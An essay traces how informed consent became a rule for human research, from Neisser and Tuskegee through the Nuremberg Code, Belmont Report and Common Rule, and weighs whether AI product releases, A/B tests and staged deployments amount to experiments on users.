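# Consent in research on people, and whether the same rule should govern the deployment of AI systems

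## How consent became a rule for research on people

Informed consent is agreement that a capable person gives freely after understanding what researchers plan to do and what the risks are. Researchers normally need it from every research subject, meaning anyone they study or gather data about (recent codes say "participant"). In many countries, a committee called an ethics review board must also approve a study on people before it starts.

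No comparable general rule covers the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI), which happens when a developer releases a system for real use or an organisation uses one on people. Developers release systems to very large numbers of people, try out different versions on them and learn from the results. Few of these people have consented in a sense that a hospital's ethics committee would recognise. Some critics want the research rule extended to these releases. Others think the comparison fails because offering a product is different from running a study. The dispute depends partly on what the rule requires and what it was meant to prevent. Much of the rule arose from particular scandals.

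### Two German rules that did not hold

In the 1890s Albert Neisser, the Breslau dermatologist who had discovered the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, tested whether a serum could work against syphilis, as one already did against diphtheria. He injected eight healthy people, including young women working as prostitutes, without telling them what he was doing. Four later developed syphilis. Neisser wrote that he was fully convinced the prostitutes had caught it in the ordinary way. Moll and Krischel's *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931* (2023) quotes one of his assistants, who said that the team had left alone anybody who expressly refused, and that Neisser must have known they would never have reached their goal by telling people the whole truth.

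A Munich newspaper took up the case in 1899, the Prussian parliament debated it, and on 29 December 1900 a disciplinary court fined Neisser 300 marks. The Prussian minister in charge of medical affairs sent the heads of clinics and hospitals a directive on procedures done for purposes other than diagnosis, cure or immunisation. Doctors could not perform these procedures on minors or others without full legal capacity. They needed unambiguous consent from everyone else, given after a proper explanation of the possible harm. Only the head of the institution could carry out or authorise such a procedure, and staff had to record in the patient's notes that they had met the conditions.

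*Bar jeder Moral*, Eckart's short history of human experiments in medicine, reports that doctors seldom followed the directive. Paul Ehrlich had his syphilis drug arsphenamine tried on several hundred patients without their consent. In 1912 a Berlin tuberculosis researcher had 53 orphans vaccinated without asking their guardians.

In 1930, doctors in Lübeck gave children a tuberculosis vaccine that a laboratory had contaminated with live tuberculosis bacteria, and more than seventy people died, most of them children. In response, the Reich Minister of the Interior issued the *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931). The guidelines distinguish "innovative therapy", a new treatment meant to help the patient, from "scientific experimentation", which serves research alone. Both require unambiguous consent from the subject or a legal representative, based on information the doctor provides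 beforehand. The only exception is for a new treatment in an emergency, when consent can't be obtained. The guidelines also forbid doctors to exploit social hardship, to experiment on the dying, or to run any experiment that endangers a person under 18.

The guidelines stayed formally in force throughout the Nazi period, until 1945. Doctors at Dachau exposed prisoners to the air pressure of extreme altitudes, in a series of experiments whose design included the subject's death, and later chilled prisoners to study hypothermia. At Buchenwald and other camps, doctors infected people with typhus to test vaccines. At Ravensbrück, others infected women, mostly Polish resistance fighters, with gas gangrene. Eckart estimates that such experiments probably had several tens of thousands of victims.

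He argues that the 1931 guidelines had little effect because their wording was too abstract for daily research, they weren't taught, and no institution checked studies. No wording could have protected prisoners from a state that backed the experiments. But doctors had also ignored the 1900 directive in ordinary peacetime hospitals, and the lack of checks explains much of that failure.

### The Nuremberg Code

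In late 1946 American prosecutors put 23 people on trial at Nuremberg for their part in these experiments. The historian Paul Weindling counts them as 20 doctors and three SS administrators. The court had no accepted international standard to judge them by. In April 1947 Leo Alexander, a physician working with the prosecution, drafted a memo with six requirements for legitimate research. The judges revised his list and expanded it to ten points for their verdict that August, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*.

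*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Under its first article, the person must have the legal capacity to consent, be free to choose without force, fraud, deceit, duress or any other pressure, and know and understand enough to make an informed decision. The experimenter must therefore explain the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, its methods, the hazards to expect and the possible effects on health before accepting consent.

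Only one of the Nuremberg Code's ten articles, the longest, covers consent. The others require, among other things, that the experiment be expected to produce results for the good of society that no other method could, that it build on animal studies, and that its risk never exceed the importance of the problem. Subjects may end the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them. The scientist in charge must stop it if injury or death becomes likely.

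The Code had little immediate effect on research elsewhere. Eckart points out that it had no means of control or punishment, the same gap as in 1931, and that the victors of the war broke it hundreds of times. By his figures, radiation experiments exposed some 23,000 Americans between 1945 and the 1970s, nearly all of them poorly informed about the dangers. In one study, researchers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encouraged schoolchildren to join a science club and then served them breakfast cereal and milk containing radioactive isotopes.

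### What American researchers kept from their subjects

In 1966, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Ethics and Clinical Research", in which Henry Beecher, professor of anaesthesia at Harvard Medical School, described 22 medical studies from prominent institutions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017), he concluded that the investigators "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent, and sometimes without any consent. In one study, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, which can lead to rheumatic fever.

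Beecher had started with fifty examples, only two of which mentioned consent. The historian David Rothman reports in *Strangers at the Bedside* that Beecher had also read 100 consecutive studies from a single year of what he called an excellent journal, and judged 12 of them unethical. That figure is one reader's judgement of published descriptions, not a measured rate. Beecher said that even if only a quarter of the suspect studies were truly unethical, the problem would be serious. He printed no names, and he told a colleague that he wanted to spare the investigators criminal proceedings, according to *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, by Harkness, Lederer and Wikler.

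Two of his examples became standard cases. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill and debilitated patients to study how the body rejects transplants. They told the patients it was a skin test. A chronology of research ethics from Missouri Western, an American university, records that nobody documented consent and that the researchers were later found to have committed fraud, deceit and unprofessional conduct.

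Willowbrook State School in New York housed children with intellectual disabilities, and hepatitis was common there. Researchers deliberately infected some of the children to follow the course of the disease and test a way of preventing it. They argued that most children at Willowbrook would catch hepatitis anyway. Unlike the patients in Brooklyn, the children had parents who consented for them. Beecher objected that the published report did not include what the researchers had told the parents about the hazards. Some parents were also under pressure to consent. When the school closed its ordinary admissions for lack of space, the hepatitis unit kept taking children, so some parents could get a place only by agreeing to the study.

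The case that changed American law came to light in 1972. Forty years earlier, the US Public Health Service had begun to observe untreated syphilis in Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. The study included 399 men with the disease and 201 without it, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. In *Racism and Research*, the historian Brandt (1978) used the officials' letters and found that the men were never told they were in an experiment. Recruiters had learned that people came only if they were offered treatment, so they told the men they had "bad blood", a local term for syphilis and several other ailments, and promised free care. Most got an ineffective mercury ointment. To collect spinal fluid to test for syphilis of the nervous system, the doctors presented the often painful puncture as a "special treatment".

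The Public Health Service regarded the project as a "study in nature", in which doctors were only watching men who would have gone untreated anyway. Brandt rejects this description. He argues that diagnosing the men already changed their situation, and that their eagerness for care contradicted the belief that they would never seek it.

Officials also took steps to keep the men untreated. In 1941 and 1942 they gave the local draft board a list of 256 men and asked it to exclude them from the draftees it sent for syphilis treatment, according to the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973). The board agreed. Penicillin was generally available by 1953, but the service did not offer it to the men. In 1969 a committee of experts discussed the study for three hours and ten minutes and let it continue.

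The Tuskegee study ended because of Peter Buxtun, who tracked venereal disease in San Francisco. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, he had campaigned against the study through official channels since 1966, without success, before he gave his material to the Associated Press reporter Jean Heller. Her story appeared on 25 July 1972. 74 of the subjects were then still alive, and Brandt reports that at least 28, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of advanced syphilis.

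The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, the federal panel that reviewed the study, concluded that it had been ethically unjustified in 1932. The panel acknowledged that it was judging an age with different social standards, with some forty years of hindsight. But it held to one basic rule, that nobody should face an avoidable risk of death or physical harm without free and intelligent consent, and it found no evidence that the men had given such consent. Documents from the study described the men as having submitted voluntarily to examination, but the panel wrote that "submitting voluntarily is not informed consent." It thought real consent would have included a warning that the men might infect friends and relatives, who were not part of the study. The panel also found the science poor. Nobody could produce a written protocol, about a quarter of the "untreated" men had received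 some treatment by 1946, and the staff had moved men who caught syphilis from the comparison group into the syphilis group.

### From scandal to regulation

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created a national commission to identify ethical principles for research. The commission's Belmont Report, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published for comment, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating individuals as autonomous agents and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished; informed consent is its main application. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. This requires an assessment of risks and benefits before a study begins. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, so it governs the choice of subjects. The report's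 example of injustice is the Tuskegee study, in which poor rural Black men bore the burden of research on a disease that was not confined to them.

Unlike a statement of principles, the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) is binding in the United States. It is the federal regulation on research with people that federal agencies fund or conduct. It grew out of rules that the health department issued in 1981, and it is called "common" because other agencies adopted the same core text in 1991. It requires informed consent, which a review board can waive under stated conditions. Consent forms may not contain wording that makes subjects give up their legal rights.

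The Common Rule also requires approval by an ethics review board, known in the United States as an Institutional Review Board (IRB). An IRB must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Because the rule applies to federally funded research, a company that studies people at its own expense often falls outside it.

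Doctors had meanwhile written their own international code, the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. Beecher welcomed it as "a more broadly useful instrument" than the Nuremberg Code, whose demands he found rigid and legalistic. The declaration's first revision, in 1975, added a duty to consult a research ethics committee, an outside check that the German rules and the Nuremberg Code had lacked. Moll and Krischel note that German and European lawmakers gradually wrote this duty into law.

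The World Medical Association has revised its *Declaration of Helsinki* repeatedly, most recently in October 2024. The current version uses the term "participants" throughout. It requires researchers to tell people about a study's aims, methods, benefits, risks, funding and any conflicts of interest. People may refuse to take part, or withdraw at any time, without reprisal. The association's summary, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*, stresses that some participants are vulnerable and calls on researchers to engage with communities. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) adds that the new text treats consent as an ongoing process, so a signature at the start is not enough.

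### What counts as consent

In 2000, Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, three bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, combined the codes in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* They begin with disclosure, which means giving people accurate information about the purpose of the research, its methods, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to taking part. The patients in Brooklyn knew they were being injected but didn't know what the injection contained. People must also understand the information and what it means for their own situation, which handing over a form does not guarantee.

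The decision has to be voluntary, and a signature doesn't guarantee that. At Willowbrook, a parent with no other way to place a child was in a poor position to refuse. The person deciding also needs the capacity to decide. Young children, unconscious patients and people with severe dementia usually need a proxy, who decides based on what the person would have chosen or, if nobody can know that, on the person's best medical interests.

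Consent must also continue throughout a study. Subjects may leave without penalty, and researchers must tell them of any new information about risks or benefits. The arrival of penicillin during the Tuskegee study was such information, but the federal panel found no evidence that the men had a choice about staying enrolled once the drug became available.

### The safeguards beside consent

Beecher believed in asking for consent but doubted that anyone could obtain it "in any fully informed sense". He put more trust in a conscientious investigator and did not favour review committees. Later regulators shared his doubt about consent but not his trust in the investigator. The reason, Emanuel and colleagues explain, is that researchers want to finish quickly, win funding and advance their careers, and such interests can distort the judgement of well-meaning people without their noticing.

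Consent is one of seven requirements on their list, which follows the order in which a study takes shape.

| Requirement | What it demands | Values behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Social or scientific value | The study could improve health or add useful knowledge, and others will learn the results | Careful use of scarce resources; no exploitation |
| Scientific validity | The method can answer the question | Careful use of scarce resources; no exploitation |
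| Fair subject selection | Scientific aims decide who takes part, not the weakness or privilege of a group | Justice |
| Favourable risk-benefit ratio | Researchers keep risks as low as possible, and benefits to subjects and society justify what remains | Avoiding harm; doing good; no exploitation |
| Independent review | People with no stake in the study can approve, change or stop it | Public accountability; control of conflicts of interest |
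| Informed consent | Subjects understand the study and decide freely | Respect for autonomy |
| Respect for potential and enrolled subjects | Researchers allow withdrawal, protect privacy, watch over welfare and share new findings | Respect for autonomy and welfare |

None of the older codes contains all seven requirements. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this to each code being a response to particular events. The Nuremberg judges, ruling on murderous experiments, wrote about consent and risk but not about fair selection or independent review. The Belmont commission, responding to Tuskegee and Willowbrook, added the protection of vulnerable groups.

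A trial can satisfy the consent requirement and still be wrong. Emanuel and colleagues give the example of trials that compared new drugs for chemotherapy nausea with a placebo, although existing medicines already helped. Learning that a new drug beat a placebo was not useful to doctors, because their patients would not otherwise have received a placebo. The trials therefore lacked value, even if the patients had consented. Paying participants more does not justify a dangerous study either. When a board weighs the risks, it does not count payment as a benefit, because a large enough payment could then justify any risk.

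Unlike the other five, consent and independent review are procedures. They protect people's interests and choices, and another procedure can sometimes do the same. Emanuel and colleagues therefore call consent necessary in most cases but not all. Under strict guidelines, for example, doctors may test emergency treatments on unconscious patients if there is no time to find a relative and experts do not already agree on which treatment is better.

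## Why research without consent is thought wrong

The consent rule was shaped by medicine, and much of its detail makes sense only there, so anyone who wants to apply it elsewhere has to ask what it is for. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) doubts that the rule itself can be applied in new settings. He proposes identifying the moral principle behind it, which he takes to be respect for autonomy, and working out what that principle requires of new technologies.

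Autonomy is one of several justifications offered for requiring consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, an entry by the bioethicist Nir Eyal, examines seven and finds a gap in each. Most of the debate is about four concerns: a person's authority over their own body and life, protection from harm, the wrong of using someone for other people's benefit, and public trust. These concerns can arise separately, as when a study is safe but overrides someone's authority, or is dangerous but has the subject's full agreement. A case outside medicine may therefore raise one concern without the others.

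### Authority over one's own body and life

The researchers who injected patients in Brooklyn with live cancer cells argued that the injection posed no serious risk, so the patients didn't need the facts to protect themselves. In *Consent in Clinical Research* (2018), the philosopher Collin O'Neil replies that the researchers still infringed the patients' right to decide what others do to their bodies. On his account, to consent is to waive a right, so a researcher needs consent when the study would otherwise infringe one, even if the risk is low.

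Since the 1970s the usual explanation of this right has been autonomy. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress compare an autonomous person, who acts on a self-chosen plan, to an independent government that sets its own policies. Ruth Faden and Beauchamp describe valid consent as "autonomous authorization": the subject understands the study and gives permission without being substantially controlled by anyone else. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Concern for her health can't explain why doctors must respect her refusal, since the transfusion would help her, so the reason seems to be that the decision belongs to her.

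But some of the worst violations barely interfere with anyone's decisions. Suppose a surgeon tries out an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without his consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the patient wasn't doing anything at the time, so the surgeon hardly stopped him from acting. It also compares two ways a doctor might check a man for cancer without permission. Examining his testicles is a serious wrong, while looking at a mole on his cheek from across the desk may not be wrong at all. The two have much the same effect on his plans, but differ in which part of him the doctor intrudes on.

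Some philosophers base the need for consent on people's rights over their own bodies. If people own themselves, as John Locke held, a doctor who touches them without permission is trespassing, however safe the touch. But ownership doesn't explain why some touches are worse than others, or why the doctor must also explain the procedure. Gerald Dworkin argues that the body is special because a person can't move out of it, as they could a badly designed house. Others argue that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control, which would explain why subjects may leave a study at any time, even after freely agreeing to it.

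On all these accounts, this first reason applies outside medicine only if someone intrudes on a matter over which the affected person has the final say. A large effect on the person's life is not enough. A patient waiting for an organ may fully understand the queue, reject it, and die because of it, but she still has no right to the next organ. Similarly, a company that changes its own product affects its users but does not necessarily infringe their rights. A critic has to identify the right infringed, such as a right over private information or over a decision that belongs to the user.

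### Protection from harm

People usually know their own interests better than a doctor does, and care about them more. Doctors learn little in training about a patient's faith, work or fears, and a researcher also has a career to advance. The right to refuse leaves the decision with the person who will suffer if things go wrong. O'Neil writes that if the researchers in Tuskegee and the Nazi camps had sought real consent, their subjects would have refused and escaped serious harm.

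The right to refuse protects people only if they can judge the risk, and often they can't. In randomised trials, chance decides who gets which treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* reviews evidence that many subjects, perhaps most, don't understand that nobody is choosing the best treatment for them, and that further explanation often fails to correct the mistake. In studies of anonymised health records, the main danger is a data breach. Few patients could assess the security of a database, so asking each of them for consent adds little protection compared with what technical safeguards and laws can provide.

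The need to protect people is therefore a reason to ask for their consent when they face a real risk that they can assess and can avoid by refusing. If they can't assess the risk, protecting them requires some other safeguard. New technology often poses risks of this second kind because, as van de Poel observes, the information that a rational person would need sometimes does not exist yet.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. On their view, patients don't have to understand every risk, but they need ready access to the relevant information in case they suspect abuse. This seems to ask too little of doctors. If a doctor explains a serious risk honestly and clearly and the patient still misunderstands it, the doctor ought to try again, even though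 nobody has deceived or coerced anyone. Still, Manson and O'Neill's argument is easier to apply outside medicine than the argument from physical danger, since a company can deceive or coerce people without putting their health at risk.

### Being used for other people's benefit

In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, split 12 sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons were back at work within a week. Lind felt strongly that sea water was a bad idea, but he gave it to two others to find out whether he was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on clinical research asks whether he sacrificed these men, who were his patients, for the benefit of others.

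A clinician owes the patient "undivided loyalty", as Resnik puts it in *The clinical investigator-subject relationship*, while a scientist has a duty to follow the study's methods. A doctor who chose treatments by tossing a coin would be guilty of malpractice, but a researcher may assign them at random and publish the result in a leading journal. The researcher is seeking general knowledge, which mostly benefits future patients.

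Emanuel and colleagues accept that subjects are a means to knowledge, but object to treating people *merely* as a means, which researchers do when they enrol people without permission for purposes they may not endorse. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further, arguing that an experiment needs the subject's body but none of the traits that make her a person who acts and chooses, so it threatens to turn her into a "thing". He thought only highly voluntary consent could prevent this, ideally from people who share the aims of the research.

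This way of thinking is usually credited to Immanuel Kant. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* gives the standard version, in which respect for people's worth as rational beings entails a duty to respect their choices. Eyal (2022), in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, doubts that the idea comes from Kant, because Kant asked whether a person *could* consent to a certain treatment, not whether she did.

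The philosopher Alan Wertheimer questions whether research deserves special treatment. Drivers expose their neighbours to pollution, ambulances endanger pedestrians for the sake of the patient inside, and factories expose workers to risks for the benefit of customers. Nobody demands a review board and a long consent form for these activities. Critics call the stricter rules for research "research exceptionalism", and some of them would require only agreement and a fair wage, as in a factory. Research also differs less from medical care in practice than in theory. Many researchers care about their subjects, some clinicians care mainly about money, and independent review can make a trial safer than ordinary treatment.

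These comparisons are a stronger argument against the paperwork than against consent itself. A researcher can't do the study without the subject, whereas a driver doesn't need the pedestrian, whose risk is a side effect of the trip. A factory does need its workers, but it has to hire them first, and few people would defend a factory that put people to work without their knowledge.

Research can still be unfair when people consent to it. A poor man may be able to get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. He consents, and joining leaves him better off. If having no decent alternative made his consent involuntary, as some ethicists hold, a rich patient with cancer couldn't consent to chemotherapy. If the researchers wrong him, they more plausibly do so by offering unfair terms. Wertheimer has argued that researchers must share the benefits of a transaction fairly, and O'Neil cites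 this as a duty that participants may be unable to waive by consenting. *Addressing Potential Exploitation In Clinical Research on Human Subjects* examines the wider claim that research can exploit people who have consented and come to no harm.

Outside medicine, the charge of using people is strongest when an organisation needs to learn from them and gives them something worse than it would if it were thinking only of their good. Research ethicists call the resulting danger a "net risk", meaning a risk that the possible benefits to the subject don't justify. This includes cases where the subject benefits but would have benefited more from an available alternative, such as a better and more expensive drug. A company imposes this kind of risk when it gives some customers a version of its product that it expects to be worse, in order to measure the difference. The charge is weaker if the company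 gives everyone the version it believes to be best and observes the results.

### Public trust

The argument from trust concerns the effects on people outside the study. People who distrust doctors avoid treatment, ignore medical advice and stay out of trials. Eyal (2012) sets out the argument in *Using informed consent to save trust*: society needs this trust, so jeopardising it is usually wrong; coercion, deception and manipulation jeopardise it, so they are usually wrong. The argument applies even to medically safe acts. A forced physical examination may injure nobody and still reduce public trust once people hear about it.

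Protecting trust in research can also require more than consent. In his 2022 essay, Eyal imagines a volunteer who wants to join an important study that is likely to injure her seriously. Researchers might have reason to turn her away, because her injury could damage trust in research generally.

The argument is weak as a complete account of the rule. It makes the wrong depend on the chance of getting caught, so whether a doctor may secretly give someone a drug would depend partly on how easily a laboratory could trace it. It also gets the victim wrong, since most people think the doctor wrongs the patient he drugs, not only the future patients who will lose confidence in medicine. Some philosophers answer that the doctor betrays trust the patient has already placed in him. This answer gets the victim right, but it can't explain why an assault by a stranger is about as bad.

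Protecting trust is a reason to require consent in another field only if something valuable depends on that trust and people are likely to withdraw it if they learn what was done without their consent. Whether they would withdraw it has to be settled by evidence. If people trust an institution more than it deserves, losing some of that trust may do them good.

### A harmless experiment that nobody discovers

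Suppose a surgeon adds a harmless dye to an anaesthetised patient's drip to see how fast the blood carries it. The dye disappears within the hour. The patient recovers as expected and never learns about the dye, and the result helps other people.

The need to protect people from harm does not easily explain what was wrong in this case, because the patient was not injured. Defenders of this explanation can reply that the surgeon might have been mistaken about the dye, and that a rule allowing researchers to decide for themselves which secret experiments are harmless would let dangerous ones through. The Brooklyn researchers were also sure that their experiment was safe. This is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not show that the surgeon wronged this patient. The explanation based on trust has the same problem. A general policy of secret experiments would be unlikely to stay secret,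 but this experiment damaged nobody's confidence.

The surgeon's act is still wrong for the other two reasons. He put something into the patient's body without permission and made her serve a purpose she had no chance to accept or reject. His motive for keeping quiet may make the wrong worse. O'Neil distinguishes between researchers who skip consent because asking would be too burdensome and those who skip it because they expect people to refuse. The first group may believe that everyone would have agreed. The second group's justification depends on the expected refusal, and O'Neil finds its legitimacy "highly questionable".

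Many people who condemn the dye experiment accept a version in which the surgeon only studies anonymised records of past operations. O'Neil calls this practice fairly uncontroversial as long as researchers protect confidentiality. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* disagrees. It counts the fear of lost privacy or stigma as a harm in itself, and argues that people have values at stake in what research their records support. People who never find out about the research don't feel that fear, but their values are still at stake. For example, someone who opposes cloning might have a complaint if scientists used leftover samples of her blood to perfect it, even if she never heard of the work.

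Keeping the research secret may also be wrong in itself. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* cites surveys in which many people wanted to know whether they were in a study even when researchers had no duty to ask for their consent. On this view, telling people is a way of respecting them even when they cannot refuse.

So a critic of a harmless, undiscovered software test can't rely on harm or lost trust. The critic has to argue that the test used people or intruded on something that was theirs to control, as the dye intruded on the body.

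### Does consent protect only the body?

Software doesn't enter anyone's bloodstream, so one may conclude that the consent rule doesn't apply to it. Ordinary practice gives this view some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent notes that in most commercial transactions the law does not require sellers to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it. Governments run health campaigns without asking each person they influence. Friends, teachers and shop windows also change people's moods and beliefs all the time, and nobody could live under a rule that required permission for every influence.

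Some software can affect people physically. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a study of technology tests in everyday settings, includes trials of self-driving cars on public roads. It also includes street lights meant to alter the mood of people out at night and social media algorithms that do the same to users, which are harder to classify. The people who happen to be there become subjects, possibly without knowing it.

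Those who would extend the rule to such cases point out that it has always covered more than the body. John Stuart Mill, whom bioethicists often cite in its defence, wrote: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Most research guidelines make reviewers consider psychological, economic and social risks as well as physical ones. In one well-known dispute, researchers used DNA samples from members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona to study the tribe's origins. They concluded that its ancestors had crossed from Asia, which contradicted the members' view that the tribe originated in the Grand Canyon. The concern here was about belief and identity rather than the drawing of blood, though philosophers disagree about whether learning the truth can harm a person.

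In a thought experiment from the philosophy of medicine, a doctor cures an unwilling patient with a magic wand, without touching him. If that is still wrong, consent must also protect people from something other than physical contact. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that this protection weakens gradually beyond the body. Touching an unwilling person's body is worse than touching his shoes, but touching his shoes is still a small transgression, even when he isn't wearing them.

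The bodily view rightly starts from the fact that a doctor normally needs permission to touch someone, while nobody normally needs permission to influence someone. Anyone who says that software wronged its users by changing their mood or beliefs therefore has to show how this differed from ordinary influence. The difference might be deception, concealment, or interference with a decision people regard as their own, such as a vote or a choice about medical treatment.

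The relationship between the people involved also matters. Many people accept a ban on smoking in bars that pushes smokers to quit by adding to the stigma of smoking, but most would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell for the same purpose. A program that talks privately with one person, who relies on its answers, is arguably more like the doctor than the ban.

### Why consent is neither necessary nor sufficient

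Emanuel and colleagues hold that informed consent is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ethical research. If they are right, establishing whether users agreed is not enough to settle the question about AI.

Consent is not sufficient to justify a study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a laboratory that studies how victims recover from abuse. Its researchers recruit competent adults, tell them everything, obtain their consent, and then abuse them physically and emotionally for a week. The participants' consent doesn't settle whether a week in a laboratory would resemble real abuse closely enough to teach anyone anything, or whether the researchers could learn the same thing more safely. Even if the study would be informative and no safer method existed, almost everyone in research ethics would forbid it, because researchers are responsible for how they treat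 people, including those who consent.

One might object that this is paternalism, which overrides adults' choices for their own good. But subjects often misunderstand what they are agreeing to, and stopping someone from drinking poison that he takes for water does not override his considered choice. This reply does not cover the well-informed volunteer in the abuse laboratory. In his case, the argument rests on the limits to what researchers may do to anyone.

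Consent is not always necessary, because another procedure can serve the same purposes. According to Emanuel and colleagues, consent is meant to let people control whether they enrol and to ensure that they take part only when a study fits their values and interests. A research advance directive can serve both purposes by recording which studies a person would accept if she later lost the capacity to decide. Requiring the subject's own consent in every case would also rule out research on young children and people with advanced dementia, including research that might help them. By one estimate, about 70% of the medicines that children receive have never been tested in children, even for basic safety and efficacy.

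Trials that compare two treatments already in common use are more disputed. In 2014 a group of bioethicists argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that some of these trials don't need full consent, because patients would receive one of the two drugs anyway and a lengthy consent process may do more harm than good, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Patient Consent to Research Not Always Necessary, Bioethicists Say* (2014). For O'Neil, the answer depends on whether people have a right not to be experimented on, separate from their right not to be treated without consent. If they do, agreeing to take a drug doesn't amount to agreeing to have it chosen at random. The same question arises when a company randomly assigns versions of a product to customers who agreed to use the product but not to be part of a test.

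Even where full informed consent is unnecessary, some of its requirements still apply. A nurse taking blood need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle, but she may not hold down a patient who refuses. Doctors who run emergency trials on unconscious patients should still tell them afterwards what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that informed consent is a bundle of requirements, some much stricter than others. The case for requiring all of them grows with the risk, the impact on a person's life, and how private or controversial the matter is. It also grows when the person in charge has a conflict of interest and nobody supervises them, as is often true of a company testing its own product.

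## Deciding whether an AI deployment is an experiment

Hospitals constantly change how they work and measure the results, so American regulators have had to say when this counts as research on people. Companies that release AI systems change their products and measure the results in much the same way. Whether they are experimenting on their users depends on the definition of "experiment", which is narrower in law than in everyday use.

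### What the law counts as research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). It doesn't explain "generalizable", but the word is usually taken to mean findings that hold beyond the people and place studied. An activity that meets the definition is research whatever the organisation calls it, so a service programme can include research.

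The rule also requires a human subject. A living person is a human subject if an investigator gathers information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains or uses their identifiable private information. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes counts as intervening, so showing people altered content on a website can count.

The definition of research excludes journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and national security operations. A health authority that tracks injuries from consumer products is therefore not doing research. A manufacturer that tracks them on its own initiative can't rely on the public health exclusion, and there is no exclusion for product testing.

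### Applying the definition to four activities

Suppose university researchers secretly post AI-written comments in an online forum to measure whether the comments change people's opinions. This is clearly research with human subjects, even though it is done secretly, because the researchers investigate systematically, want to learn about persuasion in general, and interact with the people they study.

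A plain release is just as clear a case. If a company sells a chatbot and does not try to study what happens, it is not investigating anything and so is not doing research, however risky the chatbot is and however many people use it.

An A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product, is harder to classify. It is systematic, but if the company only wants to know which greeting keeps its own customers subscribed, the knowledge is local and the test probably falls outside the definition. A test with the same design may fall inside if the company wants to know whether people in general trust software more when it flatters them. Users can't tell the difference, and the effect on them may be identical.

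HHS's *Quality Improvement Activities*, a set of answers for hospitals, is the closest official comparison for a staged release, in which a company starts with a small group and watches the results. In one example, several hospitals introduce a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then check whether errors fell as expected, which is not research. But a hospital that introduces an untested treatment may be doing research if it also collects outcomes to establish scientifically how well the treatment works. A company is like the first hospitals if it only checks whether its system performs as earlier tests predicted, and closer to the hospital with the untested treatment if it doesn't know how the system will affect people and wants to find out. Many staged releases of AI models probably have both aims.

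Publication doesn't determine whether a project is research. HHS notes that people publish accounts of non-research activities for many reasons, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. A company therefore can't take a study outside the definition of research by keeping the results secret.

Defining research by intention has an odd result for AI. A company that carefully studies how its new system affects people comes closer to doing research than one that releases the same system without studying its effects.

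Other definitions avoid part of this problem. According to Marshall University's guidance for its researchers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines research as any experiment that involves a "test article" and one or more human subjects. Test articles are products the agency regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. An experiment of this kind counts as research even if the manufacturer says it only wants to learn about its own product. Most chatbots are outside the FDA's authority, but the definition shows that a regulator can define research without asking whether the knowledge gained is general.

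### Miller's complaint about GPT-4

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the company was running an enormous behavioural experiment without oversight. He wrote that he would need a review board's approval to study even ten people, while OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data from more than 100 million, some of whom were telling the chatbot about their illnesses. He thought the company was seeking generalizable knowledge, in the form of trained model parameters and insights into machine learning and human behaviour. In his view, an honest consent form would have warned users that their data could help build systems that might take their jobs, flood them with propaganda or threaten humanity's survival.

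Miller's argument is strong when a company studies how people behave with its chatbot, because that can produce general knowledge about people. The argument is harder to make for model parameters. They allow a model to respond to text that wasn't in its training data, but nobody can read them as findings, and using a person's messages to improve a product is not obviously a study of that person.

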